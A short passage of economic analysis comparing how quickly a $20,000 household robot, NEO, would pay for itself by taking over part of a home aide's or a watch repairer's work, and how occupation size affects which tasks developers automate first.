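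Unlike a copy of software, each additional robot is expensive to make. NEO's launch price was $20,000. If it could take over a fifth of an aide's work, it would save about $7,200 a year and pay for itself in just under three years. If it could take over a fifth of a watch repairer's work, it would pay for itself in about 17 months. These calculations leave out maintenance and training, but they show that the buyer's decision depends on the worker's pay, not on how many people have the same job.

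The number of workers would still matter to whoever trains the robot. Lifting a box is useful in hundreds of occupations, while replacing the hairspring in a watch is useful in very few and may require finer hands than a household robot has. Neither home care nor watch repair gets much physical automation today, so their difference in size has little visible effect. If robots became capable enough for both, developers would have to choose which to work on first, and the 4.3 million aides would be a much more attractive market. Better robots could therefore strengthen the market-size effect in manual work.
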